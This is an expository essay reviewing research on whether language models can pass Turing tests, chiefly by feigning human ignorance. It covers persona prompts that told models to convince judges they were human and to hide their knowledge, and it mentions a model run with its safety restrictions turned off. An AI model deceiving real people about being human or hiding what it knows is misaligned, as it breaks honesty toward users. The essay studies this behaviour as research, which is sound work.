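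Matching the human success rate on every question isn't enough to pass as a person, because someone who knows one fact about a subject is likely to know others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all people follow football and can answer ten easy questions about it, while the other half can answer none. Each question then has a success rate of 50%. A machine that tossed a coin for each answer would match that rate, but it would usually get between three and seven right, and nobody in this population would get such a score. It would do better to decide at the start whether it follows football and answer accordingly, which is one advantage of giving it a character to play.

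People also sometimes don't know things because they haven't made the effort to work them out. In another of the 2014 conversations that Warwick and Shah print, a witness says that he is almost six feet tall and weighs just over ten stone. When the judge asks for his body mass index, he types "i have no clue", although it is about 19 by the figures he has just given. He was presumably the human, since the other witness claimed to be a young boy, as the chatbot Eugene Goostman did. A machine imitating him would have to leave the calculation undone, even though it had the figures it needed.

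A machine can avoid some of the work of feigning ignorance by declining to answer, like Turing's witness who said it never could write poetry. But people decline some questions much more often than others, so the machine still needs to know which ones. Feigning ignorance is therefore a skill, and it requires knowing much more about people than the facts alone. Real ignorance can replace this skill only if the machine happens to be ignorant of the same things as people. How well current models can feign ignorance is an empirical question.

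### The Generalized Turing Test

Nothing in this problem is special to people. Any agent that tries to pass as another must hide whatever the other lacks. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, define a version of the imitation game for any two agents that can exchange messages. Agent A tries to pass as agent B, and the judge is also a B. Half the time the judge talks to another fresh copy of B, and half the time to A, which has instructions to imitate B. The judge then says whether the witness was a B. If p(A, B) is the probability that the judge is right, A passes against B, written A ≥ B, when

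p(A, B) ≤ 1/2 + ε

where ε is a small margin above guessing. Turing's two-party game is roughly the case in which B is a human being.

The symbol ≥ suggests a ranking, and a ranking requires transitivity, so if A passes against B, and B passes against C, then A should pass against C. The first two results don't guarantee the third. B can imitate C, but A may not be able to, because A has only shown that it does what B does when B is asking the questions, and B may never ask a witness to imitate C. A also has to fool C instead of B, and C may ask about quite different things.

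Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that transitivity does hold under some further conditions:

- When B is the judge, it sometimes (with probability at least ζ) asks the witness to imitate C, and then questions the witness just as it would if it were itself imitating C in the judge's role. The rest of the time, it judges at least as well as guessing.
- B's imitation of C as a judge is statistically close to the real C, with an error of at most γ.
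- A does at least as well when told directly to imitate C as when it imitates B imitating C, except with probability at most δ.

If A passes against B with margin α, and B passes against C with margin β, then A passes against C with margin

ε = α/ζ + β + γ + δ

The first term can easily weaken the result. If α is 0.02 but B asks for an imitation of C in only one game in ten, α/ζ is 0.2, and C could be right 70% of the time. Mitropolsky and colleagues do not claim that any current model meets the conditions. With ε set to zero, slightly under 60% of the chains in their experiment were transitive.

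The experiment used nine language models from around the start of 2026 and 2,160 games, in which the judge could send up to 40 messages. The table shows how often each model fooled the others, and how often it judged correctly when half the witnesses were copies of itself.

| Model | Fooled the judge | Right as judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 81.0% | 76.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 77.2% | 74.7% |
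| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 55.0% | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 68.0% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.5% | 56.8% | 65.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.5% | 57.8% | 57.1% |
| Mistral Large | 49.5% | 44.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.5% | 51.3% | 45.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 38.0% | 51.0% | 44.5% |

The averages rank the models in much the same order as ordinary benchmarks do, although the game has no fixed questions. GPT-5.4 was unusual because it fooled other models more than any rival did but was a poor judge. It judged nearly every player to be a different model. It rejected Gemini in 36 of 38 games and Claude Opus in 39 of 40, but recognised its own copies in only 7 of 39. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing had a similar worry in 1952, that jurors who were afraid of being fooled might call every witness a machine.

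### Stronger agents imitating weaker ones

If ability were all that mattered, a strong model could pass as a weak one by holding back, but a weak model could not pass as a strong one. The results for the most unequal pair fit this pattern. When Ministral 8B, the lowest scorer, posed as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini caught it in 24 of 25 games. When Gemini posed as Ministral, Ministral nearly always accepted it, whether Ministral had one question or eight.

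But this may reflect Ministral's weakness as a judge more than Gemini's skill as an actor. Ministral also accepted Qwen3 32B in 23 of 25 games, and Qwen accepted Ministral in 24 of 25. When a stronger agent imitates a weaker one in this test, the weaker one is the judge, so a good imitation and a bad judge can produce the same score.

Mitropolsky and colleagues also ran a small trial in which a third model judged. Gemini, as the judge, rejected all of GPT-5.4's attempts to pose as DeepSeek or Qwen, both weaker models. This suggests that holding back convincingly is harder than the Ministral result implies, but Gemini rejected almost every imitator of every model, so it may just have been a strict judge. When DeepSeek judged, it accepted most imitators of any kind.

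An imitator needs knowledge of its target as well as ability. Mitropolsky and colleagues describe an agent whose copies all know a secret password and ask for it. No outsider, however capable, can pass as a copy without first meeting one and learning the password. They also ran games in which the imitator could question a copy of its target beforehand. Gemini's imitation of Claude Opus became almost impossible to detect, but its imitation of Mistral Large, a weaker model, got worse. They read ten conversations from pairs where the preparation had hurt and found that the imitator sometimes exaggerated the target's habits. A machine that has learned that people often forget things could similarly pretend to forget too much.

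Style may also matter more than knowledge. Mitropolsky and colleagues told some judges to ignore style and claims about identity, and to ask at least one question of substance. Without these instructions, Claude Opus caught Gemini in 22 of 40 games and Qwen in 24 of 25. With them, it caught Gemini in 1 of 25 and Qwen in 7 of 25. When it was also told to ask the hardest questions it could check, it caught Gemini in 5 and Qwen in 15. Hard questions exposed Qwen's weakness much more than any difference between Claude Opus and Gemini.

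Turing described in 1950 how a computer with enough storage and speed could mimic another digital machine so well that no interrogator could tell them apart, provided it had a complete table of how that machine behaves. More capable computers have more storage and speed, but they don't automatically have such a table, and nobody has one for a human being.

On general knowledge, a current language model in a Turing test is a stronger agent imitating a weaker one, and the judge is also weaker. If human judges were like Ministral, the model could pass without much care. But a person can find it suspicious that a witness knows the answer to an obscure question, even if they don't know the answer themselves. The judge who rejected Cynthia Clay presumably knew less about Shakespeare than she did, and rejected her for that reason.

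## What judges went by in tests with language models

Judges rarely check whether a witness knows too much. In the best-documented experiments with language models, judges made small talk in most games, and the most common reason they gave for a verdict was how the witness wrote. A witness's knowledge or ignorance affected some verdicts, but the researchers did not design these experiments to measure how much.

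### Five-minute games against a person

The main evidence comes from the experiments in which GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games. Jones and Bergen described them in a preprint in March 2025 and more fully in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* in May 2026. For the five-minute games, they recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The average age was 21 for the students and 39 for the online players.

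Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge wrote first, nobody could send two messages in a row, and no message could be longer than 300 characters. The machine's replies arrived after a delay based on the length of the messages, to make speed less of a clue. At the end, the judge chose which witness they thought was human and typed a reason. Judges went into the next round without finding out whether they had been right. After exclusions, there were 1,023 games. The median conversation had eight messages, so a typical judge sent each witness about four.

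There were six machine witnesses. GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B were each tested with and without a persona prompt (written instructions on what character to play and how to write). The baselines were GPT-4o, without a persona, and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. The table shows how often judges picked each machine as the human.

| Machine witness | Win rate with students | Win rate with online players | Overall |
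|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With its persona, GPT-4.5 won significantly more than 50% of its games in both groups, so judges took it for the human more often than they did the real person. LLaMa with a persona was not significantly below 50% in either group. Without a persona, both models clearly failed with the students. Online, they technically passed, because their win rates of 42% and 47% were not significantly below 50%. But each played only 70 to 76 games there, so a win rate would have had to be about 40% or lower to count as a failure. Passing by this criterion is easier when there are fewer games.

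In the bottom two rows, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it could have answered almost any factual question the judges thought of. ELIZA has no general knowledge and follows rules for turning the judge's own words into replies. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One found it sarcastic, and another didn't think an AI would be so rude.

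### A persona that knew less

Both kinds of prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human. They also included information a human player would have, such as the instructions for the game, news from after the model's training, and local details like the pay for online players or the psychology courses on offer. Without this information, the model's answers could have exposed it, because a student who has never heard of the courses in her own department seems at least as odd as one who knows the capital of every country.

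The persona prompt then added the character of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. It also included a statement that the model did not have "expansive world knowledge". With these additions, GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% to 73%, and LLaMa's from 38% to 56%.

The prompt changed the model's style, personality and apparent knowledge all at once, so the test can't show whether the feigned ignorance made the model seem human. Slang could account for most of the effect. Separating the effects would require at least four versions of the prompt: one that changes only the style, one that changes only the knowledge, one that changes both and one that changes neither. Jones and Bergen recommend more rigorous work on which features of a prompt make a model seem human.

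The researchers had picked this persona after trying five prompts and seven models, so 73% is the result for a combination that had already done well, and another persona might do much worse. The selection shouldn't have inflated the figure, since they measured it in new games.

### What judges asked about

Jones and Bergen sorted 1,023 games by what the judge had tried, and a game could fall into several categories. In 61% of games the judge made small talk, for example about the witness's day or job, and in 50% the judge asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% the judge asked whether the witness was human. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning, including knowledge of current events, in only 12% of games.

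In nearly nine games out of ten, then, the judge asked no quiz question, such as the capital of Australia, so the machine had no need to feign ignorance. It might still have shown too much knowledge when discussing its hobbies, but few judges tested its knowledge directly. They had time to learn a lot from such questions. With the earlier figures for a machine that knows 98% of the answers and doesn't hide it, four right answers to ordinary quiz questions favour "machine" by about 13 to 1.

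Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen note that the models learned from a lot of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can imitate such answers fairly easily. The same text is also full of facts, but most people can describe being in love, while few can name the highest mountain in South America, so only the factual answer helps a judge tell the two witnesses apart. Judges who said strange things or tried to trip up the models with odd instructions were right most often, though few did so and they may have been better judges to begin with.

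The students were better judges than the online players and asked more questions about logic and mathematics. The online players were more likely to ask about emotions or to try to get the witness to say something taboo. The gap between the groups was largest in games with questions about logic, mathematics or current events. But the students' choice of questions can't fully explain their success, because they did better than the online players with every strategy except one.

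Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had more in common with their human witnesses, and could ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. Such questions reverse the usual difference in knowledge, because the person knows the answer and the machine may not. The students still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 69% of games.

### Verdicts that cited ignorance

When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's language (27%), such as a typo or a more "human" way of writing, or how the conversation flowed (23%). Many said they just had a feeling. Judges cited knowledge and reasoning much less often.

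However, verdicts that cited a *lack* of knowledge were among the most accurate. One judge chose a witness who "didn't know something that any AI should know". Another chose a witness whose error made them seem more human. The other especially accurate reasons were about how a witness dealt with questions, such as always answering with another question.

Verdicts based on a witness's apparent ignorance were highly accurate, which suggests that ignorance was still a sign of a person in these games, even though some of the machines were told to show it. If the machines had shown ignorance as often as the people did, judges who picked the witness who seemed ignorant would have been right only about half the time.

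But this result is exploratory. Judges gave their reasons after the game, and people are not always right about what persuaded them. The analysis also pools very different opponents. A judge who faced GPT-4o without a persona probably saw a much greater contrast in knowledge than one who faced GPT-4.5 with a persona, and judges usually identified GPT-4o correctly anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges cited ignorance in 50 games, 40 against machines they identified correctly 80% of the time and ten against GPT-4.5 with its persona, which they identified correctly 27% of the time. They would be right in about 35 of the 50 games, or 70%, even if noticing the ignorance had not helped them.

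A judge can also cite ignorance only if a witness has shown some, so the result doesn't apply to games in which the subject never came up. It doesn't show that judges would do better by deliberately asking hard questions. Jones and Bergen don't list tests of knowledge and reasoning among the most accurate strategies.

UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* goes further than the results do. In it, Bergen says the models won because they made mistakes as a human would, not because they showed off what they knew. If those mistakes had fooled many judges, we would expect verdicts that cited a mistake to be wrong quite often, but they were among those most often right. A mistake could still make a witness seem natural without the judge mentioning or even noticing it. Testing this would require counting each model's mistakes and checking whether it won more often when it made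 them.

### Judges who could only read

Earlier tests gave very different results depending on how researchers ran them. In a two-party test that Jones and Bergen cite, judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time, both with personas. In three-party tests with older language models, judges picked out the machine more than 90% of the time. The three-party format is probably harder for the machine, but the models and prompts also differed, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

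Whether the judge can ask questions also matters. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) showed finished conversations to people who had taken no part in them, and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All these readers were less accurate than the judges who had asked the questions, and overall they did worse than chance. They judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they did real people.

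Readers have to rely on the questions the original judge asked. If those were only about hobbies, a reader can't find out that the witness also knows organic chemistry.

The largest study so far, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), mostly used judges of this kind. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. The six tasks were writing captions for pictures, associating words, holding a conversation, naming the main colour of an image, naming the objects in an image, and moving the eyes around an image. A judge usually saw a single answer or a finished conversation and had to say whether a person or a machine had produced it.

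An earlier manuscript of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, reports that judges in the conversation task correctly identified human speakers 66% of the time but machines only 47% of the time. The average, 57%, is not far above guessing. It was 60% for conversations about technology and 53% for those about music. The machines may have revealed more knowledge when discussing technology, but they may also have written about it in a more recognisable style, and the difference is not large.

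The researchers then ran a test closer to Turing's game, in which judges used a mobile app to question a person and GPT-3.5 at the same time, on any subject. This time the judges identified the machine in every game. Zhang and colleagues offer several explanations. GPT-3.5 had trouble with personal and emotional questions, and sometimes refused to answer, saying it was an AI. The people were typing on phones, so their replies differed from the machine's in length and speed. Judges could also ask about advanced science, because an ordinary person, unlike the machine, struggles with the technical vocabulary of physics or chemistry.

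Zhang and colleagues mention the last explanation, knowing too much, only as a possibility. Judges had so many other clues that they may not have needed it. When the researchers asked the human witnesses to pretend to be machines, the judges still identified everyone correctly, much as Turing had predicted for a man who tried to pass as a computer.

A follow-up used Meta's Llama-3-70B with its safety restrictions turned off. In 188 games with 28 judges, the judges were no longer always right, though they did better when they could exchange more messages. This suggests that GPT-3.5's refusals had been an important giveaway, but it's unclear how important, because the follow-up also used a different model.

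None of these tasks measured factual mistakes directly, but the picture captions allow an indirect comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that captioning systems' scores on standard benchmarks were largely unrelated to how well they passed for people. For example, a system called GIT had a higher captioning score than one called BLIP, but BLIP was better at passing for a person. These benchmarks compare a system's captions with ones that people wrote, so a close match to human captions did not guarantee that judges would take the system for a person.

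Zhang and colleagues also describe a hypothetical picture of a dog so well hidden that both people and machines mistake it for a wolf. The machine is wrong but imitates people well, as it would if it answered "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. Their data don't show how often this happens.

People also overlooked clues in the answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple program on labelled captions, and without access to the pictures it recognised 72% of the human captions and 83% of the machine ones. Human judges, who saw the pictures, recognised 67% and 46%. No single feature of the text, such as word or sentence length, reliably separated human from machine answers across the tasks. The program had far more examples to learn from, and when the researchers cut its training examples to the small number people received, people did better at the captions.

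### Slang as a false clue

In Finland, judges went wrong by trusting one clue in particular. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail a Turing test in Finnish because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In an earlier imitation game, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

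Thirty-six people each played judge and witness at the same time in May 2026, in games that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The judge sent every question to both a person and the model, compared the two answers and said which was the person's. The judge gave a final verdict after at least three questions. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

The model passed by the criterion that Segersven and Henttonen had registered in advance. They subtracted the number of wrong verdicts from the number of right ones and divided by the total, which gave a score of 0.03. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But with only 36 games, a rough 95% interval for the score runs from −0.30 to 0.36, so the test can't rule out judges who are right about two-thirds of the time, which is what a score of 0.36 means when no verdicts are undecided.

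The researchers got the persona from the model itself by describing the experiment and asking for a prompt that would make a language model a believable imitator. The model proposed a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who was not trying to seem intelligent or helpful. The prompt said that this person had an imperfect memory, didn't know everything, and could forget details, be unsure or dodge a question. It also warned against understanding everything too quickly and perfectly.

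So the model included ignorance in the disguise without anyone suggesting it. Bergen also commented in the UC San Diego account that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. A newer model could evidently work out much of it when asked directly. But Segersven and Henttonen did not test the model without the prompt, so we don't know whether, or how much, the instructions about ignorance helped. They also had the model match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue.

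They then sorted the 178 judgments on individual questions by what the judge had relied on, and scored each group the same way as the final verdicts.

| What the judge relied on | Share of judgments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A personal self, such as memories, tastes and feelings | 41% | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typos | 33% | −0.35 |
| What language models can and cannot do | 14% | 0.29 |
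| Contact with the physical world | 8% | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 5% | −0.11 |

Judges who went by language did much worse than chance. Sixteen of them cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, in 23 judgments. They were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. One judge asked the witnesses what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. The person advised taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin on turning 18. The model gave the blander advice not to worry so much about what other people think. The judge took the model for the person because it had left out a comma and used a slangy verb form.

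In earlier imitation games between people, language was the most reliable clue, because outsiders don't quite talk like members of the group. These judges seem to have assumed that language would also be the most reliable way to identify a machine. A judge who assumes that machines always know the answer could similarly mistake a model that says "no idea" for a person.

The classification has no category for errors or missing knowledge. A judgment that a witness knew too much would presumably fall under "what language models can and cannot do", which had the best score. But that category contains only 24 judgments of various kinds, and its advantage was of borderline statistical significance. The two researchers also disagreed on how to classify 39% of the judgments before discussing them, so the boundaries between the categories are not very sharp.

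Segersven and Henttonen also mention a 2025 test of whether a model could pass as a rock climber. The model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. Climbers know a lot about climbing, so it did not need to hide its factual knowledge.

### Short games and casual judges

Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment to address the obvious objection that five-minute games were too short. In it, 205 people from Prolific played 396 games of fifteen minutes each and could not stop early. The median conversation had 22 messages, compared with eight in the five-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. It won 59% of its games, only just significantly above 50%. LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA won 17%.

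Both language models therefore passed again, but the extra time may have helped the judges a little. In the short games with online players, LLaMa's win rate had been 65% and ELIZA's 27%. LLaMa's drop could be due to chance. GPT-5's result is hard to compare with GPT-4.5's 76%, because both the model and the length of the game had changed. Judges of LLaMa did better in longer games within the five-minute experiments, but the number of messages made no difference in the fifteen-minute experiment.

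The Finnish games were longer still and the judges did no better, although there were few of them. Jones and Bergen accept that a test of an hour or more might be harder to pass. More time lets a judge ask more factual questions, but only if the judge thinks to ask them.

The evidence on whether expertise helps judges is mixed. In the San Diego experiments, people who said they knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots were not consistently better judges. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts, who were better than other people at recognising machine answers but no better at recognising human ones. These results don't necessarily conflict, since someone who uses a chatbot every day may know much less about how it tends to answer than someone who works on AI.

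Zhang and colleagues also tried to train judges by telling them after each practice answer whether they had been right. The judges' accuracy improved slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. With this sort of feedback, judges have to discover useful clues themselves, so it is a weak test of what they could learn. Judges told to look out for answers that few people know might improve more.

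Judges may also not have tried very hard. The students received course credit and the online players received money, and Jones and Bergen leave it to future work to test whether incentives would make judges more discerning. Their main reply is that judges caught ELIZA most of the time, but ELIZA is an easy opponent. The same judges also picked the person over GPT-4.5 without a persona in 64% of games, which is better evidence that they were paying some attention. Judges who paid none would produce a win rate of about 50%, not the 73% that GPT-4.5 achieved with a persona.

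Carelessness could still have affected which clues the judges used. If it had only added some random verdicts, careful judges using the same clues would have picked GPT-4.5 even more often. But a judge with a large prize at stake might spend those few messages on obscure facts instead of asking how the witness's day was going. We can't tell from the San Diego experiments how GPT-4.5 would have done against a judge like that.

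The human witnesses may not have made much effort. They had to convince the judge that they were human but got no advice on how to do it, while the researchers gave GPT-4.5 a character they had selected because it worked. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have done as well as the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

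## How well language models can imitate ignorance

The San Diego experimenters prompted GPT-4.5 to play a persona without much world knowledge, but did not measure which facts it then got wrong. Other researchers have measured this by having models play survey participants, schoolchildren and fictional characters. Models can easily say "I don't know" when someone tells them which fact to be ignorant of. They are much worse at behaving like a person who lacks the knowledge, and a prompt alone rarely produces a believable pattern of mistakes.

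### The melting point of aluminium

The first clear evidence came from Aher, Arriaga and Kalai's *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2023), first posted in 2022. They proposed a "Turing Experiment", in which a language model simulates a sample of people taking part in a study, and researchers compare the results with those of real participants. In three of their four experiments, the largest model they used reproduced well-known findings, such as people's tendency to reject unfair offers of money.

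The fourth experiment used general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. The model received a short text saying that, for example, Ms. Huang could not consult any sources and had to make her best guess if she was unsure. It then filled in her answer. Combining 500 surnames with three titles gave 1,500 simulated participants for each question. Aher and colleagues could compare the answers to five of the ten questions with those from an earlier study of 52 people.

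The table gives the median answer to each of those five questions. The number in brackets is the width of the range containing the middle half of the answers, so a zero means at least half of the participants gave the same number.

| Question | Right answer | People | Original GPT-3 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting point of aluminium (°C) | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
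| Earth days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |
| 100 °C in degrees Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air (metres per second) | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) |

Half of the real participants put the melting point of aluminium at 240 °C or less, while most of ChatGPT's simulated participants gave the correct figure to the degree. Aher and colleagues called this the "hyper-accuracy distortion". It also appeared when they asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old thinking about a trip to the moon. The child correctly worked out that driving 238,900 miles at 60 miles per hour would take 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

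The simulated people were also too similar to one another. One of the earlier models put the number of chromosomes in dogs at 38 instead of 78, and most of the people it simulated gave the same wrong answer.

Aher and colleagues suspected that the cause was "alignment", the later training that makes models more helpful and truthful. They tested several versions of GPT-3 that had presumably received increasing amounts of it. The original version, which had none, gave widely scattered answers, and the later versions gave more accurate and more uniform ones. This fits their guess, but OpenAI had not published the details of these models, so some other difference between them could be responsible. The original GPT-3 did not imitate people faithfully either, since its answers were more scattered than theirs on three of the five questions.

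Newer evidence supports part of the guess. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their assistant versions on five collections of dialogue. The base models gave about as much probability to what people had really said as to their own output. The assistant versions gave much more probability to their own output, which suggests that later training narrows the range of people a model can imitate. But the study measured how closely the text resembled human conversation, not how much the simulated speakers knew.

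The aluminium experiment also does not show whether a model can imitate ignorance when asked to. Its prompt did not specify Ms. Huang's age, schooling or gaps in her knowledge, so the results show only that the models did not imitate ordinary ignorance without being asked.

### Simulated pupils who score too high

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used nearly 72,000 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils, aged eight to eleven, to 750 questions about short texts. They gave six models the same texts and questions, told them to answer as a typical pupil of ten or eleven would, and added that the pupil might not always be right.

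The models were compared with half of the pupils, who averaged 69%. The models averaged between 96 and 99%, and the stronger ones were slightly further from the pupils' average: GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% and the older, smaller GPT-4o-mini 95.8%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.5% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 97.2%. The models' scores also clustered near the top. A program that guessed at random averaged only 38%, but the spread of its scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was.

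The prompt may not have made clear how weak the pupil was, so Balog and Bakken told two of the models that the pupil was a below-average reader who got about two questions in three right. Llama-3.3-70B scored about the same as before, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within about seven points of the pupils' average. A prompt can therefore work, but not reliably.

The answers to these questions were in the texts, so the models had to pretend to misread them, which is a little different from pretending not to know a fact. An, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, found the same problem in mathematics. They gave three models 379 algebra questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and told them to play students at five levels of ability. The models got at least 96.8% right at every level, including when they played a "struggling student who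 has low mastery of most algebra concepts".

### The number of errors, the questions and the wrong answers

A language model imitating ignorance can match people at three levels: how many questions it gets wrong, which ones, and what wrong answers it gives. If a real class averages 69%, a simulated class with the same average makes the right number of errors, even if it fails the easiest questions and gets the hardest ones right.

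Researchers can match the number of errors exactly with a simple program, without any help from the model. Balog and Bakken randomly replaced right answers with wrong ones in the models' nearly perfect results until the average score matched the pupils'. But the questions' order of difficulty was then almost unrelated to their order for the pupils, with rank correlations of 0.07 and 0.09 for the two models they tried. Like error consistency, this comparison is based on which questions people and machines miss, but it uses the share of a group that gets each question right.

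School mathematics is the subject in which models have come closest to missing the same questions as humans. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, used 631 multiple-choice questions from the American national assessment, which publishes the share of pupils who get each one right. They asked ten open-weight models to simulate whole classes, with pupils at four skill levels in roughly the proportions found in real classes. The correlation between the simulated and real success rates reached 0.75 in fourth grade, 0.76 in eighth grade and 0.82 in twelfth grade. Simulating a class worked better than asking a model directly how many pupils would get a question right.

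These correlations are high, but they measure only whether the same questions are relatively hard for real and simulated students. A simulated class that scored exactly 20 points too high on every question would correlate perfectly with the real one, even though it made too few errors.

Some of the simulated errors were probably the models' own mistakes. Google's Gemma models produced the best results, and they were worse at the questions than most of the others. What is hard for a weak model may also be hard for a child. But weakness at mathematics isn't enough to produce good simulations. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3-8B correctly answered similar shares of the questions when they weren't simulating students (83% and 81%), yet their correlations for eighth grade were 0.72 and 0.44.

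There is less evidence on whether models can give the wrong answers that people would give, and it is mixed. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a collection of real pupils' answers, includes a test of whether models can predict which wrong answers pupils would choose. Models had moderate success with the most common wrong answer, but most did no better than chance with the least common. A model that can't tell which mistakes are rare may well make a rare one when it tries to seem human.

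Language models' real errors may resemble human errors more closely than feigned ones do, though none of these studies compared the two directly. Liu and colleagues found that when models answering normally get a question wrong, they tend to make the students' most common mistake. A model trying to answer correctly may be misled by the same wrong answer as a student, but a model feigning ignorance of an answer it knows has to predict which wrong answer a student would choose.

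Prompting alone does not reliably make a model match even the number of errors people make. Models can partly match which questions people get wrong, at least for a group of pupils and a familiar kind of test. None of these studies shows a model that reliably gives the same wrong answers as people.

### What one particular person knows

These comparisons are with groups, but a witness in a Turing test is one person, whose knowledge should be coherent. Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge*, tried to predict what particular people know. They collected the Google search histories of 316 German-speaking adults and the text of the pages each person had visited, and gave everyone 36 general-knowledge questions with four options each. For each question, a program picked the five most relevant passages from the person's pages and gave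 them to Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, which had to predict the person's answer.

The model chose the same answer as the person 31% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This is a real effect, but it isn't useful for imitation, because the participants were right 64% of the time and a program that always gave the correct answer would have matched them that often. The model was also poor at predicting which questions a person got right. Its predictions were correct in 54% of cases, while a program that always predicted "right" would have been correct in 64%.

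Wigbels and colleagues also tried other small models, with up to seven billion parameters. The largest matched people's answers 60% of the time with their search histories and 61% without them, so it probably matched them mostly by answering correctly. None of these models is close to the strongest available, so we can learn little from the study about what a leading model could do with the same information.

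A better model might not help much if the information is missing. A search history shows what people looked up, but not what they have never heard of. It can also mislead, since people often search for things because they don't know them, and may soon forget the answers. Among the 95 people with the largest collections of text, predictions were better for those with more text, so more data may help.

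### Characters and respondents who know too much

Imitating ignorance should be easier when the instructions say exactly what a character cannot know. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with 480 short scenes. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse. The model plays a bystander who does not speak Spanish, and a companion asks what the mechanics said. The model can read the Spanish, but the bystander should not be able to answer.

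A character might also mention the right place by guessing, so each scene had a twin that was identical except for the hidden object and place. Zhang counted how often a character mentioned its own scene's secret and subtracted how often it mentioned the twin's. If characters only guessed, the two counts would cancel out.

Across 11 open-weight models, the difference was 67 percentage points for speech the character could not understand and 72 points for speech it could not hear. But when Zhang asked the models separately what the character could perceive, ten of the 11 correctly answered in at least 87% of scenes that it could not understand the foreign speech. In one reply, the character denied understanding the speech and then revealed its topic: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

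Zhang suggests that models learned this from fiction, which often tells readers what was said in a foreign language or what a character failed to notice. A model that continues a scene therefore tends to write with all the facts. Consistent with this, models that wrote the character's reply as the author of the scene leaked almost as much of what the character didn't know as models that spoke as the character.

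Five of six proprietary models rarely leaked facts their characters weren't supposed to know. In the main tests, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 had leak rates of at most one point, Claude Opus 5.5 at most about five, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most nine. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 36 points in one condition. In another, its rate fell from 26 points to three when it had more time to reason. These models still used the facts their characters were allowed to know, so they weren't just refusing to answer.

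Some models' success depended on how Zhang laid out the scene. Changes that should make no difference, such as reformatting the same information, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from zero to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from almost zero to 13. The other four proprietary models stayed at one point or below. Several leading models can therefore keep a clearly marked secret, which is much easier than working out what an ordinary person doesn't know.

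The secret in these scenes was part of the prompt, but most of what a machine must hide in a Turing test is knowledge it learned in training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, using simulated survey respondents. They took obscure but real products, companies and organisations, and invented a twin with a similar-looking name for each. For example, the twin of psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, was "Psyllyer humb". They told the model to play someone who had never heard of the item, then asked it to rate the item from 1 to 7.

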